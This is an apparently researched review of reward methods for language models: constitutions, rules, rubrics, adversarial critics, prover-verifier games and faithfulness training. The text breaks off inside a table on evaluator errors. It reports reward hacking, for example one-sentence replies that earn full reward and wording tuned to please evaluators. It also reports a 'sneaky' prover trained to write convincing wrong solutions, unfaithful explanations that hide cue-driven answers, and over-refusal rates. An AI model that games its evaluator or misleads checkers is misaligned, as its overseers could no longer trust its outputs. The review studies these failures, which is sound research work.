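Constitutional AI in 2022 and OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards in 2024 both used written standards to teach models how to handle harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for Constitutional AI. For each of 182,831 prompts, a model compared two replies using a randomly chosen principle, such as picking the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gave the two replies became training targets for a preference model, which also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

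The results depended on how these verdicts were used in training as well as on the principles. Keeping the judge's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to all-or-nothing verdicts. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came close to 0% or 100%, and the generator learned to give more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%, an adjustment that is not part of the 16 principles.

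Crowdworkers then compared 24 versions of the finished models in conversation, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. In these comparisons, models trained on AI feedback were more harmless than equally helpful models trained on human labels. The models trained with AI feedback almost never evaded a question and usually explained their objections.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the human labels. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the human training labels had not received this instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the change in standard rather than the change in who applied it.

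Bai and colleagues also found that the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of revised replies. With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful reply leaves the definition of harm to the model. They divided OpenAI's desired behaviour into yes/no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". The request determined which statements should be true. A refusal to help with a crime should apologise briefly without judging the user, while a reply to a safe question should not refuse.

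A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a reply. Training then used this reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability) for all the statements

The helpfulness score came from an ordinary reward model. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For any two replies, the fitting procedure minimised this penalty:

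penalty = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse reply − total reward of better reply)

The penalty is zero once the better reply scores at least one point higher than the other. The procedure fits only about 20 weights for each type of response, so it ran on a laptop in a couple of minutes. People labeled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the judge's prompts. The researchers used the judge's verdicts directly in the reward, whereas Constitutional AI first trained a preference model on such verdicts.

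Mu and colleagues compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained on human safety labels. Members of the team, who did not know which model had written which reply, judged the largest models:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
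| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and weights them equally, and the rules clearly gave a better balance only for developers who accept a similar weighting. Compared with human labels, the rules reduced needless refusals by 12.3 percentage points and increased unsafe replies by 2.7. A developer who considers an unsafe reply more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the model trained on human labels.

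The human baseline also shows how an unwritten standard can go wrong. Its first version refused every safe request in the test because too few of the labelled comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. Mu and colleagues found the problem only after training and had to fix the data by hand. In another experiment, some annotators favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the United States.

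Both projects trained models to respond better, and Constitutional AI encouraged its models to give reasons. Neither project tested whether the models' reasons were accurate or complete.

### Rubrics for medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* applied question-specific criteria to medicine and science, where the content of an explanation matters. The Scale AI researchers collected 20,166 medical and 20,625 science questions with reference answers. They used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to turn each reference answer into a rubric, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. The reference answers served as a substitute for expertise, although stronger language models had written some of them.

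One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The question's rubric gives five points each for applying the formula and stating the safer dose, four for explaining why the first dose is only partial, and three for showing the calculation. An answer of only "150 mEq" would miss most of the points, so the reward depends on the explanation as well as the answer.

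The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 replies per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and software computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge uses the whole rubric to give the reply a single rating from 1 to 10.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with a judge that had no rubric. It rated each reply from 1 to 10, either by itself or against the reference answer. Another version used the same four criteria for every question: correct, complete, concise and helpful. They tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health benchmark, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

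| Reward | HealthBench score | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Rating of the reply alone | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Four general criteria, explicit | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9% | 36.6% |

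The best rubric method beat the rating of the reply alone by a relative 28% on HealthBench (7.1 percentage points) and 13% on GPQA-Diamond (4.6 points). The abstract of the ICLR conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* reports gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the reference answer. Training with a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric raised the HealthBench score by 6.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the best rubric method. On GPQA-Diamond, the best rubric method scored 0.9 points higher than the reference answer alone, but its accuracy varied by about four points between repeated tests. The four general criteria did no better on HealthBench than no criteria. A rubric seems to convey a reference answer's content well, but the experiment gives little evidence that it works better than showing the judge the answer.

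Reference answers still help when a model writes the rubrics. In a separate experiment with training questions from HealthBench, a model trained with o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% when o3-mini had seen reference answers and 32.4% when it had not. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics made little difference, with scores of 37.6% without them and 37.2% with them, so the labels may matter less on average than the choice of criteria.

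The HealthBench test closely resembles the training reward, because it uses a language model to score each reply against criteria that clinicians wrote. A generator that learns to include more of the details rubrics typically request should do well on both. Mahmoud and colleagues found that replies can satisfy a rubric even when judges without the rubric rate them worse overall, so a higher HealthBench score doesn't establish that patients would get better explanations.

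GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because it checks only the chosen option, but the evidence from it is weaker. The best rubric method scored 38.6%, compared with 36.0% for the developer's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. That difference is also within the variation between tests.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* reports broader gains across 14 benchmarks. Its method improved average results over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards by 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics, 8.4% in chemistry and 6.6% in general reasoning. The method also uses rubrics to guide the generator's search for solutions, so rubric scores may account for only part of the improvement.

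The Scale AI researchers tested judges on 3,027 pairs of medical replies, each consisting of a good reply and a version that o3 had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size identified the better reply more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved most. The test suited rubrics because o3 often worsened a reply by removing a warning or a dose, omissions that are easy to spot with a checklist.

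Training with different judges gave a less regular result. HealthBench scores were:

| Judge | With a rubric | Without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric raised the result by 4.7 points for the smallest judge but by only 0.1 for the next smallest. With rubrics, the 7-billion-parameter judge did better than the two larger Qwen judges. A small judge with a rubric can evidently provide a useful reward, which makes training cheaper. But each figure comes from a single setting, and the irregular pattern suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

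### Changing the standard during training

Checking every criterion can take a lot of computation, and a fixed list may become less useful as the generator improves. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to look for the most likely fault in each reply. An outside validator then checks whether the fault is real. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is, the generator gets 1 if it isn't, and the other model gets 0. Both models keep training, so the critic has to find new faults as the generator fixes old ones.

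In principle, a single check can test the generator on its whole rubric, because a perfect critic would pick the criterion the reply is most likely to fail, and a reply that met that criterion would meet the others. A real critic sometimes picks the wrong criterion, and the method still needs a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the generator ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

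They tested the method on short biographies, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The validator was FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. The main alternative, FactTune-FS, checks every claim in every reply. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
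| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS and made slightly fewer errors, but its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. FactScore provided both the training verdicts and the test results, so any errors it consistently misses would affect both.

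Wu and colleagues also report that RLAC needed about 67,000 checks before 84% of its facts were correct, compared with 368,000 for FactTune-FS. This is one of the few direct measurements of learning speed in work on written criteria, but it is speed per check. The totals suggest that RLAC was slower per round of training.

With ten replies for each of 120 people and four checks per reply, RLAC makes 4,800 checks per round, so 67,000 checks take about 14 rounds. FactTune-FS checks roughly 30 claims per reply, or about 37,000 per round, and would have reached the same level in about 10 rounds. RLAC's share of correct facts fell slightly at first, from 65.3% to 64.1%, while the critic was still learning to find real errors. Because RLAC makes fewer checks in total, it saves time or money when each check is slow or expensive. The number of checks doesn't include the compute needed to run and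 train the critic.

Testing computer programs takes few resources, so running fewer tests matters less there. RLAC ran 192,000 test cases during training, compared with 7.86 million for a method that used a fixed set of tests, and it trained on about a tenth as many problems. Its average score across the programming benchmarks was 53.2 with one starting model and 56.6 with another, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for the fixed tests. Wu and colleagues say that the main difficulty in programming is that nobody can list every possible test, and that a critic can help by proposing tests missing from the list.

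Training the critic also affected how much the generator wrote. With Qwen3-4B, a fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than one that kept learning (82.5% against 81.7%), but the biographies contained fewer correct facts on average (17.8 against 21.6). With the fixed critic, the generator had raised its score largely by making fewer claims. A critic that looks only for false statements would have the same weakness when a patient asks about warfarin, because it would not penalize an answer that leaves out the dose limit. A critic could propose "states the maximum dose" as a criterion, but the validator would need to be able to check for omissions.

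Other systems rewrite the rubric. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, which builds pairs of preferred and less preferred replies from the generator's own output. A judge with fixed weights scores both replies using the current rubric. The more the preferred reply outscores the other, the better the rubric, and this signal trains the model that writes rubrics. The generator then trains on the improved rubrics and produces new replies for the next comparison.

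If every reply to the warfarin question now advises against ibuprofen, that criterion no longer separates good replies from bad ones, so a useful new rubric might cover the dose of paracetamol. But the new rubric could also be based on an irrelevant difference between the pairs, such as length. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops in which the criteria drift along with the generator. A developer would also have to save every version of the rubric to know later what the generator had learned from.

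### What developers disclose about released models

Companies now use written criteria to train large models, but their technical reports give few details. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek uses rules and tests to compute rewards for tasks that are easy to check. For tasks that are hard to check, the company replaced its learned reward models with rubrics. The model that generates the answers also judges them, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging.

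DeepSeek says this arrangement gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a minimal set of human annotations. The account of this stage omits the rubrics, the weights, the number of annotations and the judge's error rate. It also includes no comparison with a separate judge, which matters because a model that judges its own work may miss errors that come from its own misconceptions. For example, a model that wrongly believes ibuprofen helps blood to clot could make that claim in an answer and then approve it.

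The rubrics also affect the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, then trains the final model to match their output probabilities. Even someone with all the rubrics would have to find out how much of each specialist's behaviour carried over to the final model.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists three aims for training in general conversation: basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the particular task. The reward combines fixed rules, learned reward models and language-model judges. According to the report, rules are precise but cover little, learned reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, and language-model judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. Z.ai also trained on replies by human experts because optimising only on model-written text tended to produce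 verbose, formulaic prose.

The report calls correctness a prerequisite for the other two qualities but doesn't explain whether a factual error cancels the credit for an empathetic reply or only reduces the total. In a reply about warfarin, that choice could determine whether kind but dangerous advice scores higher than blunt but correct advice. The description of the reward also omits the criteria's wording and weights and the judges' error rates. Neither company reports results for the same model trained without written criteria, so these reports show that the method is in use but provide little evidence of how well it works.

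### Whether written criteria make training auditable

Written standards can be audited because people can read and correct them. Bai and colleagues argue that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if the principles stay hidden. Writing the principles down lets outsiders see the choice and object to it. It can also make faults faster to fix. When Constitutional AI's models became too harsh, the researchers could rewrite the principles, whereas Mu and colleagues had to repair thousands of human comparisons to stop their baseline from refusing safe requests.

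Readers can find faults in a published rubric that its writers missed. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes. The paper says that meeting such a criterion is good, and explicit aggregation gives it a positive weight. But the pitfall criterion in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks", meaning the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly. A judge that took this literally would credit a reply for leaving out the warning.

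About 20,000 of the medical criteria are pitfalls, and the instructions for writing them call for openings such as "Does not mention". In a later test, removing the pitfalls raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.4%. The researchers suggest that models have trouble anticipating serious mistakes, but confusing wording could also have contributed. Because the criteria are written out, a reader can question their wording, which would not be possible with a learned reward model that had a similar fault.

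Critics can reply that a readable standard may still hide the decisions that matter. "Less harmful" doesn't settle whether refusing a worried patient is more harmful than giving imperfect advice, so the judge decides. Weights also contain value choices, even though they look more exact. *Rubrics as Rewards* converts "essential", "important" and "optional" into 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so a reply could make up for missing an essential safety warning by meeting one important and one optional criterion.

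When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, the model generally made more needless refusals. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made the model safer. The rules stayed the same throughout, so a reader could not have predicted from the rules alone how often the model would refuse.

Implicit aggregation, the most effective method in *Rubrics as Rewards*, is harder to audit than explicit aggregation. The judge gives a single rating, so nobody can tell how it balanced the criteria. With explicit aggregation, an auditor can see which criteria a reply met and recalculate its reward. The explicit method scored 2.1 points lower on HealthBench with GPT-4o's rubrics, but some developers might accept that to get a reward they can check.

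Scale is another obstacle. Bai and colleagues criticised human labels because nobody can grasp tens of thousands of them together, but the two datasets in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain about 305,000 criteria, which are also too many to grasp together. An auditor can still look up the rubric for a disputed question or read a random sample, which is more useful than a bare preference label. Sixteen principles are much easier to read in full, but they leave far more for the judge to decide.

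*From Constitutions to Control* asks the judge for reasons, which helps an auditor find verdicts where the judge misread a reply. But those reasons, like a generator's explanations, may not reflect what produced the verdict. Comparing verdicts on replies that differ in only one respect gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether that difference changes the verdict.

Publishing a standard also doesn't settle who should choose it. Bai and colleagues picked their principles for research and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already agreed on a policy and did not study how they would reach agreement. They released their code, rules and judge prompts, which is more than the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 provide. However, the policy they published was a simplified example that did not reflect any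 policy in use.

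## Studies of explanation quality

Researchers usually use language models to judge whether an explanation is clear, and have seldom compared those judgments with what people can follow. Two training experiments did include people. In one, 75 contractors checked solutions to school maths problems, and in the other, 45 participants tried to work out a decision from an explanation of it. Both found that training against a suitable evaluator made explanations more usable than the alternatives did, but neither tested whether the explanations were faithful. The experiments that train for faithfulness use language models as readers, and their results are mixed.

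### Helpful and misleading solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the larger test at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the model started solving each problem several times in one reply, and its text later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

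Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution, including its working, was correct. Before the model was trained, they could reliably tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. After training, they were slower and less accurate, and the decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues used a much smaller model as the evaluator, typically with about a thousandth of the generator's training compute. The idea is that if a weak model can check a solution, a hurried person may be able to check it too. The prompt gives the generator either a helpful role or a misleading one, which the paper calls "sneaky". In both roles the generator should convince the evaluator, but its solutions should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

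Training runs in rounds, and each round has two stages:

1. A fresh evaluator learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the starting model and from the generators of earlier rounds, and the known answers supply the labels.
2. A fresh copy of the generator trains against that evaluator with PPO, on a separate set of problems.

The misleading solutions exist mainly to toughen the evaluator, which would otherwise see only honest mistakes. The reward depends on how far a solution's score lies above or below the average for the same problem and role:

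| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the misleading role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, scored 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, scored 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Right or wrong, scored below average | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that the small evaluator rates as unconvincing loses a full point, even in the helpful role. This pushes the generator to write solutions that are easy to check, and probably explains some of the lost accuracy, because a sound method that the evaluator can't follow gets no reward.

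Kirchner and colleagues also tried gating, in which the evaluator's score counted only when the solution was right in the helpful role or wrong in the misleading one, but this worked less well. The two roles drifted into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the evaluator learned to recognise the styles instead of the mistakes.

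### What the human checkers could do

In the main test, the contractors made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Their accuracy and speed on the helpful solutions improved from round to round. By the end, they could check the solutions about as well as those of the starting model, and the trained model solved substantially more problems. (The paper plots the contractors' accuracy in graphs, so the direction of these changes is clearer than their size.)

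The method therefore preserved legibility more than it improved it. The starting model had been trained on human-written maths, and its solutions were already easy to follow. Legibility improved relative to training for correctness alone and to the early rounds of the game.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the misleading solutions harder to catch as training went on. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The examples do show the flaws getting subtler. An early misleading solution includes speculation about why someone is selling lemonade. A later one calculates what two flatmates will each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a $50 gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raises the number of gallons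 needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. The rest of the solution is orderly and easy to read.

Training behaved similarly with evaluators that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the generator's compute. With a much smaller evaluator, the text degenerated, and with one as large as the generator, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each evaluator size, so better settings might widen the range of sizes that work.

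Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the model's accuracy at 60% after training for legibility, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. This loss is called the "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate it, because the model had to use a single text both to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. They suggested leaving the working unchanged and training another model to turn it into an explanation.

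### Solving first and writing up afterwards

Kim and Lee tried the split. They trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and then froze it. A translator rewrites each of its solutions for a small evaluator, and a misleading version of the translator argues for wrong answers. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly weak model, and the evaluator from Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems was:

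| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy disappears because the solver produces the answer before clarity affects the reward, and the translator only has to keep that answer. If the reward depended only on how convincing the text was, the translator could argue for a different answer, and the reader would be checking a solution to which the solver had contributed nothing. Kim and Lee therefore separately penalise any rewrite that changes the answer. They call the match between the two answers faithfulness, and the translator achieved it 99.8% of the time.

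This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense. A translator could discard the solver's working, invent a neater argument for the same number, and still get a perfect score. A patient could then receive a correct paragraph about platelets even though that reasoning had played no part in the decision. The Prolog experiments had a similar gap, since the reasoning was separate from the program that was checked.

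The reward also gives the translator some reason to sound convincing when the solver is wrong, which happens on 43% of the test problems. A translator that corrects the answer loses 2 points. If it keeps the wrong answer, the penalty grows as the evaluator's score rises above average, which should discourage persuasive write-ups of mistakes. But any below-average score is penalized a flat 2 points. With four rewrites per problem, no score can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so a rewrite that keeps a wrong answer always loses less if it scores above average than below.

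The 35-point gap between the decoupled method and the ordinary game is probably not all due to decoupling. In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the model wrote its proof without reasoning first, which they name as another possible main cause. Their study had no human readers. They observed that the rewrites generally became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that people check them more accurately.

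### Explanations that reveal a decision

An explanation can also succeed by letting a reader work out what somebody decided. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to explain the moves of agents in the game StarCraft II and the answers to multiple-choice questions. The model sees the situation but not the decision, so it can't just restate the decision. Three other language models read the explanation and estimate how likely each possible decision is. Each sentence is rewarded according to how much it raises the estimated probability of the actual decision, and the explanation gets an extra point at the end if it leads to the right prediction.

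The three readers' estimates are noisy, so another network learns to produce cleaner ones. Without this network, GPT-4o's success rate at inferring the answers on MathQA, a set of maths word problems, fell from 80.4% to 69.4%. The supporting proof assumes that the readers differ from people by random noise, so it does not cover a bias that all three readers share.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues then asked 45 people to infer the MathQA answers from explanations. For comparison, they used explanations from models trained with DPO and with ReFT, a method for improving reasoning:

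| Training | GPT-4o infers the answer | People infer the answer | People rating it most logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zeng and colleagues | 80.4% | 89.2% | 60% |
| ReFT | 76.3% | 63.5% | 23% |
| DPO | 75.3% | 59.1% | 17% |

Sixty per cent of participants also found the new explanations the least demanding to read, and 46% found them the easiest to act on.

The new method's lead over ReFT is about 4 points when GPT-4o reads the explanations and about 26 when people do. One possible reason is that GPT-4o can solve many of these problems itself and so supply what a poor explanation leaves out, which a person in a hurry may not do. If so, testing with a model reader would understate the differences that matter to people. However, each participant saw only three problems, so the human figures are based on a small sample.

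This test also mixes legibility with correctness. On MathQA, the decision to be inferred is the correct option, so an explanation passes if it solves the problem. In one medical example, the untrained model attributed a patient's numb thigh to a filter in a vein, while the trained model attributed it to a compressed nerve, which was the correct option. The second explanation is medically better, but it doesn't show why any agent chose that option. Some explanations also state the answer outright. Hiding those statements lowered GPT-4o's score on MathQA from 80.4% to 76.8%, so most of the reasoning pointed to the answer without them.

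The method also does not establish that the explanations are faithful. The explaining model has no access to the process behind a StarCraft agent's move, so it can only reconstruct the agent's reasons. Its reward favours explanations that let a reader identify the move, even if they get those reasons wrong.

### Explanations for recommendations

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Model Based Explainable Recommendation with Explainable Quality Reward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph to personalise explanations of why someone might like a film, restaurant or hotel. The graph links users, items and concepts from past reviews, such as "action" or "director". Software follows the paths from a user to an item and collects up to ten concepts. A language model such as GPT-2 then uses those concepts to write the explanation.

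The reward combines two scores. One measures how similar the explanation is in meaning to the chosen concepts. The other comes from a network trained to distinguish the model's explanations from good human ones, where "good" means that concepts make up a large share of the words. A short review that explained one strong reason in plain language might not count as good.

With both rewards, the average number of relevant concepts in an explanation rose from 2.17 to 2.35 for films, from 2.80 to 3.00 on the review site Yelp, and from 3.74 to 4.19 on TripAdvisor. The wording also overlapped more with real reviews. The trained model recommended *X-Men* to one user for its "impressive wolverine character", and praised the director's vision to another user who often mentioned directors.

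No people rated these explanations. The measures count words and concepts, much as the path reward did in the medical experiments, and the training rewarded nearly the same thing. The concepts come from the graph model that predicts the user's rating, so they have some connection to the recommendation. But Yang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether removing a concept would change the predicted rating, so the explanations could be well personalised and still unfaithful.

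### A reward gain that rephrasing reduced by 43%

A reward can also favour replies for sounding well reasoned. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that after GRPO training against an evaluator of reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the replies were rephrased. Gupta and Joshi cite this figure in their survey.

They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. The only reward came from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, an evaluator that reads a solution step by step and estimates its chance of success. They then gave the trained model problems from the 2025 competition and had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. The average rewards were:

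- 0.246 for the untrained model
- 0.641 for the trained model
- 0.472 for the trained model's solutions after rewording

Training had raised the evaluator's score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. If the score had depended only on the mathematics, rewording should have made little difference.

The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. The figure also comes from only one generator and one evaluator. Tiwari and colleagues compare the reworded solutions with the untrained model's original ones, so they can't rule out that rewording itself lowers scores a little. When they reworded ordinary solutions for a larger Skywork evaluator, though, the average score fell by only 0.02. An audit of that kind would have suggested that the evaluator ignored style, but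 during training the generator learned wording that did affect its scores.

With a different evaluator, trained to find the first wrong step, the generator ended up writing a single sentence that said it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence was legible but explained nothing, and it received full reward because a reply with no mathematics contains no mathematical errors.

*PAPO* (2026) reports a similar failure in a larger model. After 1,000 training steps on step scores alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 2.4% of OlympiadBench problems. On hard problems, its replies were two to three times as long as those of a model trained on right answers, and they went off topic. They remained well formatted and looked mathematical, qualities that language-model judges tend to score highly. *PAPO* proposes a form of gating in which step scores affect training only when at least two replies in the group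 have the right answer.

### Training for faithfulness

Faithfulness is harder to reward because nobody has a set of perfectly faithful explanations for a model to imitate. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains models on constructed one-word explanations that do better on tests of faithfulness than the model's own. Other researchers test whether an explanation correctly predicts what the model will do when the question changes.

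*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses GRPO to reward a model for mentioning a factor in its explanation exactly when that factor changed its decision. For example, a patient asking about taking ibuprofen with warfarin might add, "My brother takes both and he's fine." If the model approves the ibuprofen but would have advised against it without that remark, a faithful explanation has to mention the brother. If the remark made no difference, the explanation shouldn't cite it. The reward compares explanations with the model's own behaviour and not with medical knowledge, so an explanation can earn full reward even if the reason it reports is medically terrible.

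Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models of up to 235 billion parameters to give more faithful explanations. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the options, and recorded the model's answers with and without the cue. A second language model, the simulator, read the explanation the model gave with the cue and predicted the model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the explanation counted as unfaithful, and the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the simulator predicted correctly. Training made the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

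One question was about someone who ate the last doughnut after their husband had said he was saving it. The user suggested that this wasn't wrong. Before training, the model agreed and called the matter minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally call the act unacceptable, but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The answer was the same and no better justified, but the explanation now showed that it was based on the user's view.

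On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could also raise detection by attributing every answer to a cue. In most cases, the method lowered answer accuracy by only one or two points.

The gains were much smaller for related questions, such as one with "most" changed to "least", and for cues against an option. On related questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four question sets this gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the explanation. On a measure that combines detections and false alarms, Qwen3-235B improved from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts trained separately for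 cues and for related questions, and found no transfer between the two. The model seems to have learned to disclose certain kinds of influence, which is useful but far short of reporting its reasoning in general.

In one comparison, training with rewritten explanations reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the explanations from 137 words to 187 and scored 67% on unfamiliar cues, against 81% with rewriting. The model evidently learns more from a corrected explanation than from a verdict, at least when it can write the correction itself. It could nearly always do so for cues, but only 70–80% of the time for related questions.

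*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models that decide whether to act or hold back, and rewarded them when disturbing their written reasoning changed their decisions. These models did no better than models rewarded for accuracy alone, or than the model before training. Disturbing the reasoning mostly changed its format, so a model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content. A reward would need to compare the real reasoning with meaningless filler to tell whether a model depends on the content or only on the presence of text.

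*Why2Speak* also repeated the accuracy training three times from different random starting points. The results varied more between runs than between rewards, which is a reason to distrust small gains from single runs. Hase and Potts ran each of their experiments five times.

An evaluator can judge faithfulness better if it has evidence from outside the explanation. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), Ferreira and colleagues gave a reward model information about which parts of the input had influenced the answer. This made the model less likely to reward plausible but unfaithful explanations.

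In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) let a checker experiment on the model being explained. They didn't train a generator, but their checker produces the kind of verdict that training would need. If a draft explanation says that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the checker removes the iron from the scene and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, its behaviour refutes the claim, and the system removes or rewrites the claim.

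Across 41 scenarios, another language model used the explanations to predict what the agent would do in altered scenes. Its predictions were right 46% of the time with the checked explanations, 17% with unchecked ones from the same system, and 18% when the system reflected on its draft without running the agent. A model judge rated the fluency of all three kinds at 0.96 or higher out of 1, so fluency did not indicate which explanations described the agent correctly. The tests come from each explanation's own claims, and simple claims lead to easier tests, so the 46% does not measure the share of statements that are true.

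## Experiments on reward hacking

A generator can raise its reward without improving if the evaluator misapplies the standard, for example by giving credit for a dose limit that the reply never states, or if the evaluator applies the standard correctly but the standard omits something that matters. The "python" trigger planted in the arithmetic experiments was an evaluator mistake, so a more accurate evaluator would have stopped that trick. It would not have stopped the one-line Prolog programs or the lists of eastbound trains, because both checkers worked as designed and the outputs exploited gaps in the standard.

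### Measuring the evaluator's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these failures by having different judges mark the same replies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, later marked the replies against the same rubrics.

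Before training, they compared each evaluator with the panel's majority vote on replies to 1,000 questions per field:

| Evaluator and field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
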